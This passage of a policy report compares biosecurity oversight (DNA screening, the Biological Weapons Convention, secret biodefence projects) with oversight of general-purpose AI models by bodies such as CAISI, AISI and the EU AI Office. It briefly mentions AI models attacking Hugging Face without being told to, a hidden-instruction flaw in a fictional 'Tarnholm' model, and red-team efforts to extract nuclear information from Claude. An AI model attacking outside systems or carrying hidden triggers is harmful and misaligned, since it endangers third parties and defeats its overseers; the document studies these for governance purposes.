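Private buyers can still use any supplier. A supplier that serves both private and federally funded customers will probably screen everyone, because running two systems would be inconvenient. A supplier with only private customers saves money by not screening, and may attract people whom other companies have turned away. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, also worries that someone could split an order among several companies so that none would see all of it. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change from voluntary to verified screening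 real progress, but he doubts that NIST has the money to do so much so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding and does not take full effect until October 2027.

### Attempts to cover everyone

Only a statute could require every American supplier to screen. In January 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, which Mehta and Hopkins call the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to combine the two early in the session that begins in January 2027. Legislators in California and New York have also introduced screening bills.

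Industry mostly favours mandatory screening, which is unusual for a new regulation. Large suppliers already pay for screening and want their competitors to pay for it too. Mehta and Hopkins warn that the same rules could entrench those large suppliers, since small firms find compliance harder. In a June *Open Letter* published by GEN (2026), researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

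An American law would also have some effect abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders from American customers, who buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think this could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Their estimate assumes that foreign suppliers would screen their other customers too, which some might not do.

Chapter VIII of the Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would set a binding rule for the whole EU market. Sellers of certain biotechnology products, including synthetic DNA, would have to verify that customers have a legitimate need and report suspicious transactions, regardless of who paid for the research. Member states would enforce the rule, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Peresson and Stadler want the EU to clarify how the duties would apply to suppliers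 based outside it, and to give owners of older benchtop machines more time to comply.

They support their case with a RAND Europe study, which estimated that mandatory screening in the EU would bring benefits of €4.6 billion a year, compared with €193 million for voluntary measures. The gap between the two figures is more informative than either one, because both depend on guesses about how often rare disasters happen.

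Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the Act in 2027. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported an agreement among governments in June, but it concerned a companion directive, not the regulation that contains the screening rules. Britain's 2024 guidance remains voluntary.

### Laboratories that take no federal money

Screening covers the purchase of DNA, not what a laboratory then does with it. The United States has no general system for reviewing privately funded experiments on unlisted agents. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Some of this work takes place at universities that must now report the dangerous part of it because they also receive federal grants. The rest is harder to count, because nobody has to register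 it unless it involves a select agent.

European law covers private laboratories better, at least for safety. Under a 2009 directive, anyone who works with genetically modified microorganisms in a closed facility must assess the risks and notify a national authority before starting, regardless of who funds the work. But the directive is meant to prevent accidents, and a contained project can still produce a paper that helps an attacker.

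American criminal law also applies to everyone, and it forbids possessing a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose could justify. Prosecutors can use this against a terrorist, but it doesn't cover a careless company whose purposes are entirely peaceful.

The authorities may not even know that a laboratory exists. In December 2022, a city code inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse and found an unlicensed private laboratory, with containers labelled as holding dangerous pathogens. No biosecurity agency had been looking for it. Mehta and Hopkins mention a more recent discovery of an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, which led to calls for tighter rules.

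Executive Order 14292 was supposed to address private research. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*, it called for a strategy to "govern, limit and track" certain research that receives no federal funding. According to a footnote in the July 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would need further legislation. The policy leaves private research to a working group and sets no date for a result.

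Presidents can attach conditions to federal money without asking Congress, which helps explain why four administrations in a row, from Obama's to Trump's second, have relied on funding rules. These rules can be written quickly, but the next president can replace them just as quickly, and they are weakest against people who don't seek federal funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) goes further and calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats.

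### A treaty that bans by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers government weapons programmes and binds more than 180 states. These states may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", or have weapons or equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes.

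The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no list of forbidden pathogens. Whether a state may keep an agent depends on its purpose and quantity, a rule diplomats call the general purpose criterion. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may grow bacteria that would be banned in a weapons factory. The criterion remains useful because it also covers agents that nobody had thought of in 1972.

But it is hard for outsiders to tell what biological research is for. A sample of bacteria can show what a state has, though it is little evidence of why the state has it. A laboratory that tests a vaccine against a weapon needs the pathogen, and may need some idea of how an enemy would alter or spread it. The treaty permits protective work, and its list of banned activities doesn't mention research.

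The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. From 1995, governments negotiated an additional agreement that provided for declarations and visits to laboratories, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose secrets of American biodefence and industry. Critics of the decision accepted that inspectors could miss a hidden programme but thought visits would still make cheating harder. In 2022, governments set up a working group to reconsider verification, among other subjects.

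The remaining oversight is mostly voluntary or political. States have agreed to send each other annual declarations about their biodefence programmes and high-security laboratories, but many don't, and nobody checks the declarations that are sent. A state can also complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members each have a veto. Russia complained in 2022, accusing the United States of biological weapons work in Ukraine. The Council voted down its request for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour.

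### Three secret projects

On 4 September 2001, six weeks after the United States rejected the draft agreement, the *New York Times* reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad disclosed three secret American biodefence projects.

- In **Clear Vision**, the Central Intelligence Agency built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. The copies contained no live pathogen.
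- In **Bacchus**, the Pentagon built a small germ factory from equipment on open sale, to find out whether a terrorist could do so unnoticed. It produced only harmless organisms.
- In **Jefferson**, the Pentagon planned to make an altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

The government said all three were defensive, and each had a believable defensive purpose. Soldiers would want to know, for example, whether their vaccine worked against a strain that a rival might have. Clear Vision was the hardest to defend, because the treaty bans delivery devices separately from germs. Some government lawyers had argued that a copied bomblet was not "designed" for a hostile purpose if it held no pathogen and nobody meant to use it in war. Others had argued that a bomblet is a weapon whatever its owner's intentions.

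No outsider took part in that argument. The United States had not mentioned the projects in its annual declarations, so other governments could not ask about them. Officials told the *Times* that the need to keep such work secret was a significant reason for rejecting the draft agreement.

The disclosures show how much depends on trust, though they don't prove that the United States broke the treaty. If American intelligence had found Iran copying a germ bomblet and building a hidden germ factory, Washington would hardly have accepted an assurance that Iranian lawyers had approved both. A government that sees a rival doing such work may also start its own in self-defence.

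### How current US policy treats secret work

The United States still reviews most of its own secret biodefence work. The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security have internal groups that check whether projects comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. These reviewers can see classified files and stop a project before it starts, which no foreign inspector could do. But they work for the departments whose projects they review, and the public rarely learns what they decide.

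Oversight can also lead to secrecy. The 2012 policy allowed the government to classify a project's results if they looked too dangerous to publish. Classification keeps the results from terrorists, but it also leaves fewer people able to question the research.

The July 2026 policy has no exemption for classified research. It applies to federal agencies and to scientists in government laboratories, so on paper the funding ban covers a defence laboratory as well as a university. However, the policy does not prohibit developing medical products that protect against biological weapons, so a project like Jefferson would probably need a ruling on whether making the strain was part of developing a vaccine or was dangerous research in its own right.

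If a project is "critical to national security" and its potential benefits exceed its risks, the head of an agency can request a faster review after consulting the president's science and national security advisers. The review body then has at most 30 days instead of the usual 90, but the ban still applies.

The body's independence is harder to judge. Federal agencies set it up, and its members include officials and outside experts. All members must be free of conflicts of interest. Intelligence and defence agencies must have a chance to share information with the body. The policy doesn't require members to hold security clearances, though they could not properly assess a classified project without them. The body will publish a yearly report on its recommendations, omitting anything that might compromise national security, so readers may not be able to tell how many secret projects it reviewed.

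Oversight has worked better under the Select Agent rules. In July 2019 the CDC, a civilian agency, ordered the army's main biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, to stop work on listed agents because of safety failures, including problems with its system for decontaminating waste water. The laboratory complied and did not fully resume the work for months. The CDC withheld some of the details, citing national security. Its inspectors could rule on whether the army was handling its pathogens safely, but they had no authority to decide whether the experiments were justified.

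## How far does the comparison with biosecurity carry over to AI models?

The comparison with biosecurity helps show who escapes oversight but is less useful for deciding what to do about it. In both fields, the rules depend largely on the purpose of the work or on who pays for it, and governments judge their own secret projects. But a model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and a few large companies build the strongest ones. The AI Act also applies to private developers, whom US biosecurity policy mostly does not cover.

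| | Dangerous biological research (mainly US rules) | General-purpose models (mainly the AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers oversight | Federal funding, a listed agent or a DNA order | Putting a model on the EU market, with extra duties above a compute threshold |
| Who is left out | Private laboratories working on unlisted agents | Systems used only for defence or national security, and perhaps internal models |
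| Secret state work | The government's own reviewers judge it | Each state sets and applies its own rules |
| Who reviews | Institutions, funding agencies and, for listed agents, outside inspectors | The provider, then the AI Office |
| What an inspector can examine | Rooms, freezers, stocks and records | Documents and a copy of the model, but its use only if someone keeps logs |

### Where the two fields are alike

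In both fields, two projects with the same hazard can fall under different rules. Review of an American experiment on an unlisted virus can depend on whether it has a federal grant, much as the AI Act's coverage of a system built on Tarnholm's model depends on who the customer is.

Both fields also have rules aimed at the hazard itself, but officials identify it by a rough proxy, using a list of pathogens in biosecurity and training compute in AI. The list can miss a harmless virus that someone makes dangerous, and the compute threshold leaves out a small model trained on dangerous data.

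The comparison also holds closely for secret state work. The US government itself judged its anthrax project to be defensive. Similarly, a defence ministry that trains a model to break into networks, so that it can test its own, decides for itself that the purpose is defence. Examining the anthrax or the model would not reveal whether the purpose was defensive.

Civilian regulators have more power over military work in biology than in AI. Civilian inspectors stopped work at the US army's main biodefence laboratory in 2019, whereas no civilian regulator in Europe or the United States can suspend a defence ministry's AI model.

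### What changes when the hazard is a file

Growing, storing and shipping a pathogen all take equipment and leave traces, while copying a model's weights is comparatively quick and cheap.

Copying helps inspectors in one way, because unmodified copies of a model behave alike. The AI Office could learn a good deal about the model in a ministry's system by testing the public version, as long as the ministry had not trained its copy further.

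Biology has no real counterpart to using an AI model remotely. A developer can let thousands of customers use a model without giving them a copy, but once a customer, such as an army, takes a copy, the developer loses control over that copy.

The AI regulator also has fewer organisations to oversee. The AI Office could write to each of the main developers of general-purpose models, while a biosecurity agency has to keep track of a great many laboratories, including some it has never heard of. This advantage disappears for models trained on biological data. Hopkins counted about 360 such models in a talk, *Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models*.

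### ESM3, a protein model outside the Act's main duties

The gaps in both fields affect these biological models. ESM3, which the American company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, was trained on billions of proteins, the chains of amino acids that carry out many of a cell's functions. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function and the model fills in the rest, so it can predict the shape of a known protein or propose a new one. This is useful for designing vaccines and treatments, but it might also help someone design a more harmful virus or toxin.

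Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that providers of models like ESM3 should have the Act's systemic-risk duties but currently do not. Those duties apply only to general-purpose models, so the question of systemic risk does not arise for a dangerous but narrow model.

The Act requires a general-purpose model to have "significant generality" and to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but does not say whether many tasks within one science are enough. The preamble supports both readings. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained at scale on unlabelled data, should count as general, and even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion. But Recital 99 lists text, audio, images and video as examples.

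The European Commission's guidelines suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose AI model. Under their test, a general-purpose model must be trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Qureshi and colleagues interpret "language" as human language, because the guidelines justify the criterion on the grounds that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The guidelines also give a model of "physical systems" as an example of one that isn't general-purpose.

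Even if ESM3 counted as general-purpose, it would fall short of the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the Commission would have to designate it individually. The criteria for designation in Annex XIII mention biological sequences as a type of input and output, so lawmakers had probably thought of such models.

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

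- **Designate ESM3 now.** The Commission would read "generality" broadly and then use its existing power to designate the model.
- **Revise the guidelines.** The Commission could drop the language requirement, or accept a model that does many different tasks within one specialised field.
- **Amend the Act.** The Commission could then designate a dangerous model without first finding it general-purpose.
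- **Use other laws.** The EU could add biological models to its export control list, or write risk assessments for them into the Biotech Act.

They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy but would prefer the Commission to revise its guidelines as well.

### Does the argument hold?

In practice the conclusion looks right, because a provider who reads the guidelines could reasonably decide that the Act's duties don't apply. But the case for ESM3 is weaker than the paper makes it look.

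Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download, but the training compute they give for it, 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, belongs to the largest version. Biohub's project page, *ESM3*, lists over 10^24 FLOP for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The smallest version took less than 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thirtieth of what the Commission's test requires. It therefore fails the test on compute as well as language, so a broader definition of language would not make it qualify. The largest version passes on compute, but customers can reach it only through an API with safety filters.

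To make the open version safer, EvolutionaryScale also removed data on viruses and some proteins from organisms on the US list of select agents before training it, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. Its tests suggest that this had an effect, because the correlation between the model's predictions and the measured effects of mutations fell from 0.28 to 0.17 for viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 for the rest. Someone with the weights could try to train the missing knowledge back in, so the protection may not last.

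The evidence of danger is also thin. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that the scheme combines several practical obstacles, such as getting materials and a laboratory, into a single step. GovAI's 2024 paper *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* describes novices as unlikely to use such tools successfully, since they would need both scientific and programming skills.

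GovAI, a research organisation, added that a general-purpose model could supply those skills by choosing the tool, running it and explaining the results. General-purpose models have become much better at operating software since then. If the danger arises this way, the Act covers part of it after all, because the provider of a systemic-risk model has to assess what its model can do with other people's tools.

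The legal gap is also narrower than the paper suggests. The European Commission calls its test "not an absolute rule", and a model below the compute threshold can still qualify if it is general enough. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, relies on a similar exception in the guidelines for models that fail the test. Hopkins also argues that protein sequences count as a language because the guidelines don't require the language to be human. That argument is hard to reconcile with the Commission's reasons for choosing language. The exception is a better basis for covering ESM3, though a court might decide that everything the model does is one task.

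Designating ESM3 would also be difficult because a designated model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and ESM3 cannot do most of what a good chatbot does. The Commission could reply that Annex XIII provides for thresholds specific to each type of input and output, which would let it compare ESM3 with other protein models.

Hopkins expects critics to say that regulation would stifle useful research, and answers that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties and that models built solely for science are exempt. This should reassure universities more than start-ups, which need to build products they can sell.

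Another option is a separate compute threshold for biological models, which the United States briefly had. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, President Biden's 2023 order on AI set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data a thousand times lower than for others. That threshold, 10^23 FLOP, would have covered the largest ESM3 model but not the open one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such thresholds also become outdated quickly. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* describes a later family of protein models, free to download and with at most 6 billion parameters, as a major improvement in both capability and efficiency.

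Of the four remedies, only amending the Act would let the Commission impose systemic-risk duties on a narrow model, and even an amendment might not cover a military one. If Tarnholm trained a protein model solely for a defence ministry's laboratory, to help design vaccines, the model would probably not count as general-purpose, and the ministry's system would be outside the Act anyway. The 2026 American research policy mostly doesn't cover purely computational work, so a similar project in the United States could escape it until someone made one of the designs in a laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention would still forbid turning a design into a weapon.

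### Why weapons tests need classified knowledge

To test whether a model can help build a weapon, someone has to know which answers are right. If a model gives a detailed and confident account of part of a nuclear warhead, a tester without a security clearance can't tell whether it is correct or invented. A weapons designer could tell, but their confirmation would itself be secret. American law treats most information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out.

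Testing AI models for biological risks depends less on classified information, because most of the science is in journals and an ordinary virologist can judge many of a model's answers. The classified information includes what past weapons programmes learned, what hostile groups are trying to do and where they get stuck. Without it, a tester may spend months testing a model on a step that attackers already find easy.

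Testers also restrict material that isn't classified. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 evaluations of how AI agents handle risky biological work, makes two examples public and restricts access to the full set, a practice it describes as accepted in biosecurity research.

A civilian regulator could therefore do much of the biological testing with outside experts and restricted files. Nuclear testing of AI models requires help from people who already know the weapons secrets, and France is the only EU state with nuclear weapons of its own. The AI Act gives the AI Office no right to those secrets, and France can cite Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to withhold them.

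### How governments have run the tests

In the best-documented case, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads, began trying in April 2024 to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

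After a year of this, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed company staff to receive it. The staff used the list to build a classifier, an automated filter that labels conversations as they happen.

To protect users' privacy, the developers tested the filter on more than 300 invented prompts instead of users' conversations, and the NNSA checked whether it had labelled them correctly (FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The filter was 96% accurate, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

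That figure is hard to apply to real traffic, where almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. If one conversation in 100,000 concerned weapons and the filter wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, about 99% of its flags would be false alarms. Still, the NNSA managed to apply secret knowledge in a commercial product without disclosing the secrets. It did so for a cooperative American company, and a European regulator would have had no right to the same list.

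CAISI, the American civilian testing body, gets such knowledge from other agencies. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder reported that CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses CAISI, says the agreements support testing in classified environments and that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from across government take part in the evaluations through a task force called TRAINS. Testing versions without safeguards matters for military use because they are closer to what a defence customer might get.

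Britain's AISI is also a civilian body with links to the security side of government. In February 2025 the government announced that AISI would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. AISI has also contracted out chemical and biological tests of language models (DESNZ and DSIT Group Commercial's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024)). In May 2024 it reported that several models answered more than 600 privately written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. The questions tested knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs.

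The EU's AI Office has hired contractors to help with safety testing. The tender was worth €9.08 million across six lots, one of them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). A group led by the research nonprofit FAR.AI won that lot. Over three years, the group is to model how attacks might happen, set risk thresholds, build tests and try to break models' safeguards (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). In the tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asks for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". No results appear to be public yet.

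One member of the group, SecureBio, also builds biological tests for CAISI (SecureBio (2026)). That should make European and American results easier to compare, but if SecureBio overlooks a danger, both governments may miss it.

The AI Office also depends on what companies test for themselves. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that companies' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods and formats differ so much. GovAI, a subcontractor in the FAR.AI group, adds that companies mostly evaluate the standard public version and give less consistent attention to the less restricted versions they offer trusted customers. A defence version of a model is much like these less restricted versions. Testing them separately, as GovAI recommends, would therefore help the AI Office understand military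 versions, at least where the Act's duties on models apply.

Even with better tests, a model's score would not fully measure the danger it poses. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), a data scientist who worked for years in biodefence, examines how far current evaluations are from an estimate of real-world risk. Classified knowledge can narrow this gap by showing which tasks matter, but it cannot show how many people would attempt an attack.

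### Lessons from biosecurity, and objections to them

Writers who know both fields most often conclude that the rules must cover private developers. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) bases this conclusion on decades of research policies that bound only government grantees, and describes self-regulation alone as probably inappropriate for AI trained on pathogen data. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked Congress to extend oversight of dual-use research to computational work and the private sector.

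The EU has already done this for general-purpose models, so the advice mostly concerns the United States and biological models. The objection there is cost, because a university group with a small protein model can't afford a compliance department. American scientists also already disagree about which of their experiments count as dangerous.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites interviews with 130 people from universities, government and industry. Of these, 76% called AI misuse in biology an urgent concern and 74% wanted clearer standards. The interviews show that experts are worried, but they don't measure how large the risk is.

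Another lesson is to regulate a few specific dangers instead of a whole technology. Pannu and Inglesby apply to AI models the experience biologists have gained in their long effort to identify research that could lead to severe outbreaks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general-purpose models, biological data and biological AI tools as separate problems. Narrow rules leave most research alone, but a list of dangerous capabilities can go out of date just as a list of pathogens does, and a general-purpose model may have a dangerous skill that nobody thought to list.

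Some proposals would control the data. The Johns Hopkins proposal includes a process for deciding which sensitive datasets to restrict to approved users, and the controls in the paper on pathogen data would cover newly created data. This could work where the dangerous knowledge comes from expensive experiments that few laboratories can run. It does nothing about data that is already public and offers little protection against models that are good at hacking, because they learn mostly from ordinary code.

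*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends combining safeguards in models with checks on customers and orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone with a dangerous design still has trouble making it. Cyberattacks have no equivalent of the DNA supplier, so preventing them depends more on safeguards in the model and on the targets' own defences.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and neglected accidents. It expects AI to bring more hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories into biology, many of them outside the usual safety rules. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that accidents deserve the same attention in AI, since nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack another company. The comparison is arguably weaker on containment, because biosafety relies on it while companies build general-purpose models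 to connect to other systems. This difference is smaller for a model on a ministry's closed network, but an accident there is also easier to hide.

Security rules can also hinder safety work. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that American rules against the spread of biological weapons may be making such weapons more likely. For example, a company could need a licence before its foreign safety researchers see an AI model's dangerous answers, which they are supposed to prevent. Governments have good reason to restrict those answers, but exempting approved testers would be safer than leaving the tests undone.

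## Which existing institutions can oversee a model in both domains?

No existing institution can fully oversee a general-purpose model in both civilian and security use. The US Congress comes closest in its formal powers, since its committees can demand information from both companies and security agencies, but it employs few people who could examine a model. Several European countries have review bodies that can order an intelligence service to stop an activity, but these bodies have no authority over civilian products and little over the military.

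### Six tests for an overseer

A body that oversaw a model in both domains would need:

1. a legal mandate over both civilian and security uses
2. staff with security clearances
3. access to the model, including the versions that security agencies use
4. power to compel, so that it can demand information and order changes without anyone's consent
5. independence from the agencies that use the model
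6. public reporting, at least in summary

The hidden-instruction flaw in Tarnholm's model is one example. The defence ministry found it in its own version and classified the result. An overseer would need a mandate and clearances to read that result, access to the model to check any repair, and the power to order a repair if the ministry or Tarnholm delayed. Independence matters because a ministry that relies on the model has a reason to play the flaw down. Public reporting would warn the model's civilian users.

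### The AI Office and Europe's national authorities

The AI Office can compel a model's provider but has no authority over a defence ministry. Its AI safety unit also has only about 40 people to supervise dozens of companies, according to a New York Times finding relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, complained in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

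Some Commission officials hold clearances for the EU's own classified documents, but these give them no right to read a French defence file, which belongs to France. The Office does better on independence because the Commission has no army, though it funds military AI research through the European Defence Fund.

The AI Act gives much of the supervision of AI in policing to national data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies. When a police or immigration authority develops its own high-risk system, the Act requires the technical documents to stay on that authority's premises and allows only inspectors with the right clearance to see them. EU lawmakers have therefore accepted that a civilian regulator can inspect sensitive AI without removing the files. The arrangement does not cover national security, and it is largely untested because the main high-risk duties have not started.

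Data protection authorities can also examine personal data in some security systems, but their powers over intelligence work vary by country. In Belgium, for instance, the committee that reviews the intelligence services oversees their use of personal data. Legislatures can override even a strong data protection authority. In January 2022, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own bodies, ordered Europol to delete data on people with no established link to crime. Within six months, EU lawmakers changed Europol's rules so that it could keep using such data.

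### CAISI

CAISI can test American models before release because five developers have agreed to it, though no law requires any developer to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the commerce secretary made CAISI industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. This mandate covers the model a company sells, but not what the Pentagon does with it afterwards.

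TRAINS, the interagency task force that helps with CAISI's evaluations, began in November 2024. Its first members included the Pentagon, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories. CAISI therefore relies on experts from agencies that may want to buy the models it tests. Those agencies learn what CAISI finds, but no public rule requires the Pentagon to tell CAISI how its own versions of the models behave.

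The centre has also had a turbulent year. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). One director lost the job within days of starting in April. According to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director.

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year. In June the House science committee voted unanimously to put the centre into law with $20 million a year until 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. A statute would at least stop a commerce secretary from closing the centre unilaterally.

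CAISI's independence is in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could be true for commercial models, but the arrangement is a drawback for military ones because the president also commands the agencies that use them.

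Federal AI policy overall has moved towards the security agencies. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, which coordinates policy but does not test models. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force is also supposed to consult consumers and public interest groups, and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026).

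In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. CAISI's partners still publish some related work. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a test of models' risks in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a tool for government agencies. A public test is useful to other testers, but it does not replace CAISI's reports on particular models.

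ABC News compares CAISI's model testing with car safety testing, where federal researchers crash cars into walls and share the results with the public. Those researchers can buy the car from a dealer, but CAISI cannot buy the weights of a closed model, so it needs the developer's help before it can start testing.

### AISI

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. It describes itself as a directorate of the science department. It has no statutory powers over developers, so it too tests closed models by agreement.

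AISI can download open-weight models like anyone else. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If an army built a tool on one of them, AISI could test the published weights without asking the army or the developer. It still wouldn't know how the army had trained the model further or what the tool was for.

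AISI works closely with the security side of government. Besides its work with the defence ministry's laboratory, it joined the National Cyber Security Centre in announcing measures against AI risks in October (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). The centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

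These links probably bring AISI knowledge it needs, and they do not make it a military user. But AISI is a directorate of one ministry and would find it awkward to publish a finding that embarrassed another. It publishes much about commercial models, and on 30 November the prime minister's office released a letter to the prime minister from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated the day before. Nothing comparable exists for models in military use.

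Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If Parliament gave it the power to compel developers to cooperate, it would no longer depend on their goodwill. But developers might then volunteer less than they do now, and an American company could still keep an unreleased model out of Britain.

### The NSA

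The NSA has a broader role in both domains than the civilian testers. It decides which commercial models count as covered frontier models, and a 2022 presidential memorandum gave its director power to order agencies to fix security weaknesses in national security systems. Its staff have clearances, and it uses some of the models.

Both powers concern cybersecurity, though, so they would help with the hidden instruction in Tarnholm's model but not with a targeting tool that mistakes schools for barracks.

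The NSA is also part of the Pentagon, and a flaw in software that foreign governments use is valuable to a spy agency. For years the NSA kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it used to break into computers. Someone stole and published its tool for exploiting the flaw, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack, which used that tool, disrupted hospitals across England. Several agencies take part in the US government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, but the NSA runs the secretariat. If the NSA found a way to make a widely used chatbot leak its users' documents, it would be tempted to keep that secret too.

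### Congress, inspectors and courts

Congress legislates for both domains, and it can summon companies and cut an agency's budget. Members of its intelligence committees may read classified material by virtue of their office, and their staff hold clearances. In practice, committees divide the work. The science committee handles CAISI, while the intelligence and armed services committees oversee the national security agencies. A majority from the president's party may also prefer not to press him.

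The Senate intelligence committee's study of CIA interrogations shows what a determined committee can do. Its staff went through more than six million pages and in 2014 published a summary of about 500. The CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched the committee's computers. The study took more than five years, and a study of a language model that took as long would come out after people had stopped using the model. In November 2026, Trump required contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests, which gives the administration another chance to slow an inquiry.

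The Pentagon and the NSA have inspectors general with clearances and broad access. The defence secretary can halt an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others. The same month he removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counter-terrorism programmes, leaving it without a quorum.

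Courts can bind both companies and agencies, but only when somebody brings a case. Judge Lin's account of how the Pentagon used Claude exists only because Anthropic sued. Even then, the government can ask a judge to exclude state secrets from evidence.

| Body | Mandate over both domains | Cleared staff | Access to the model | Power to compel | Independent of security users | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
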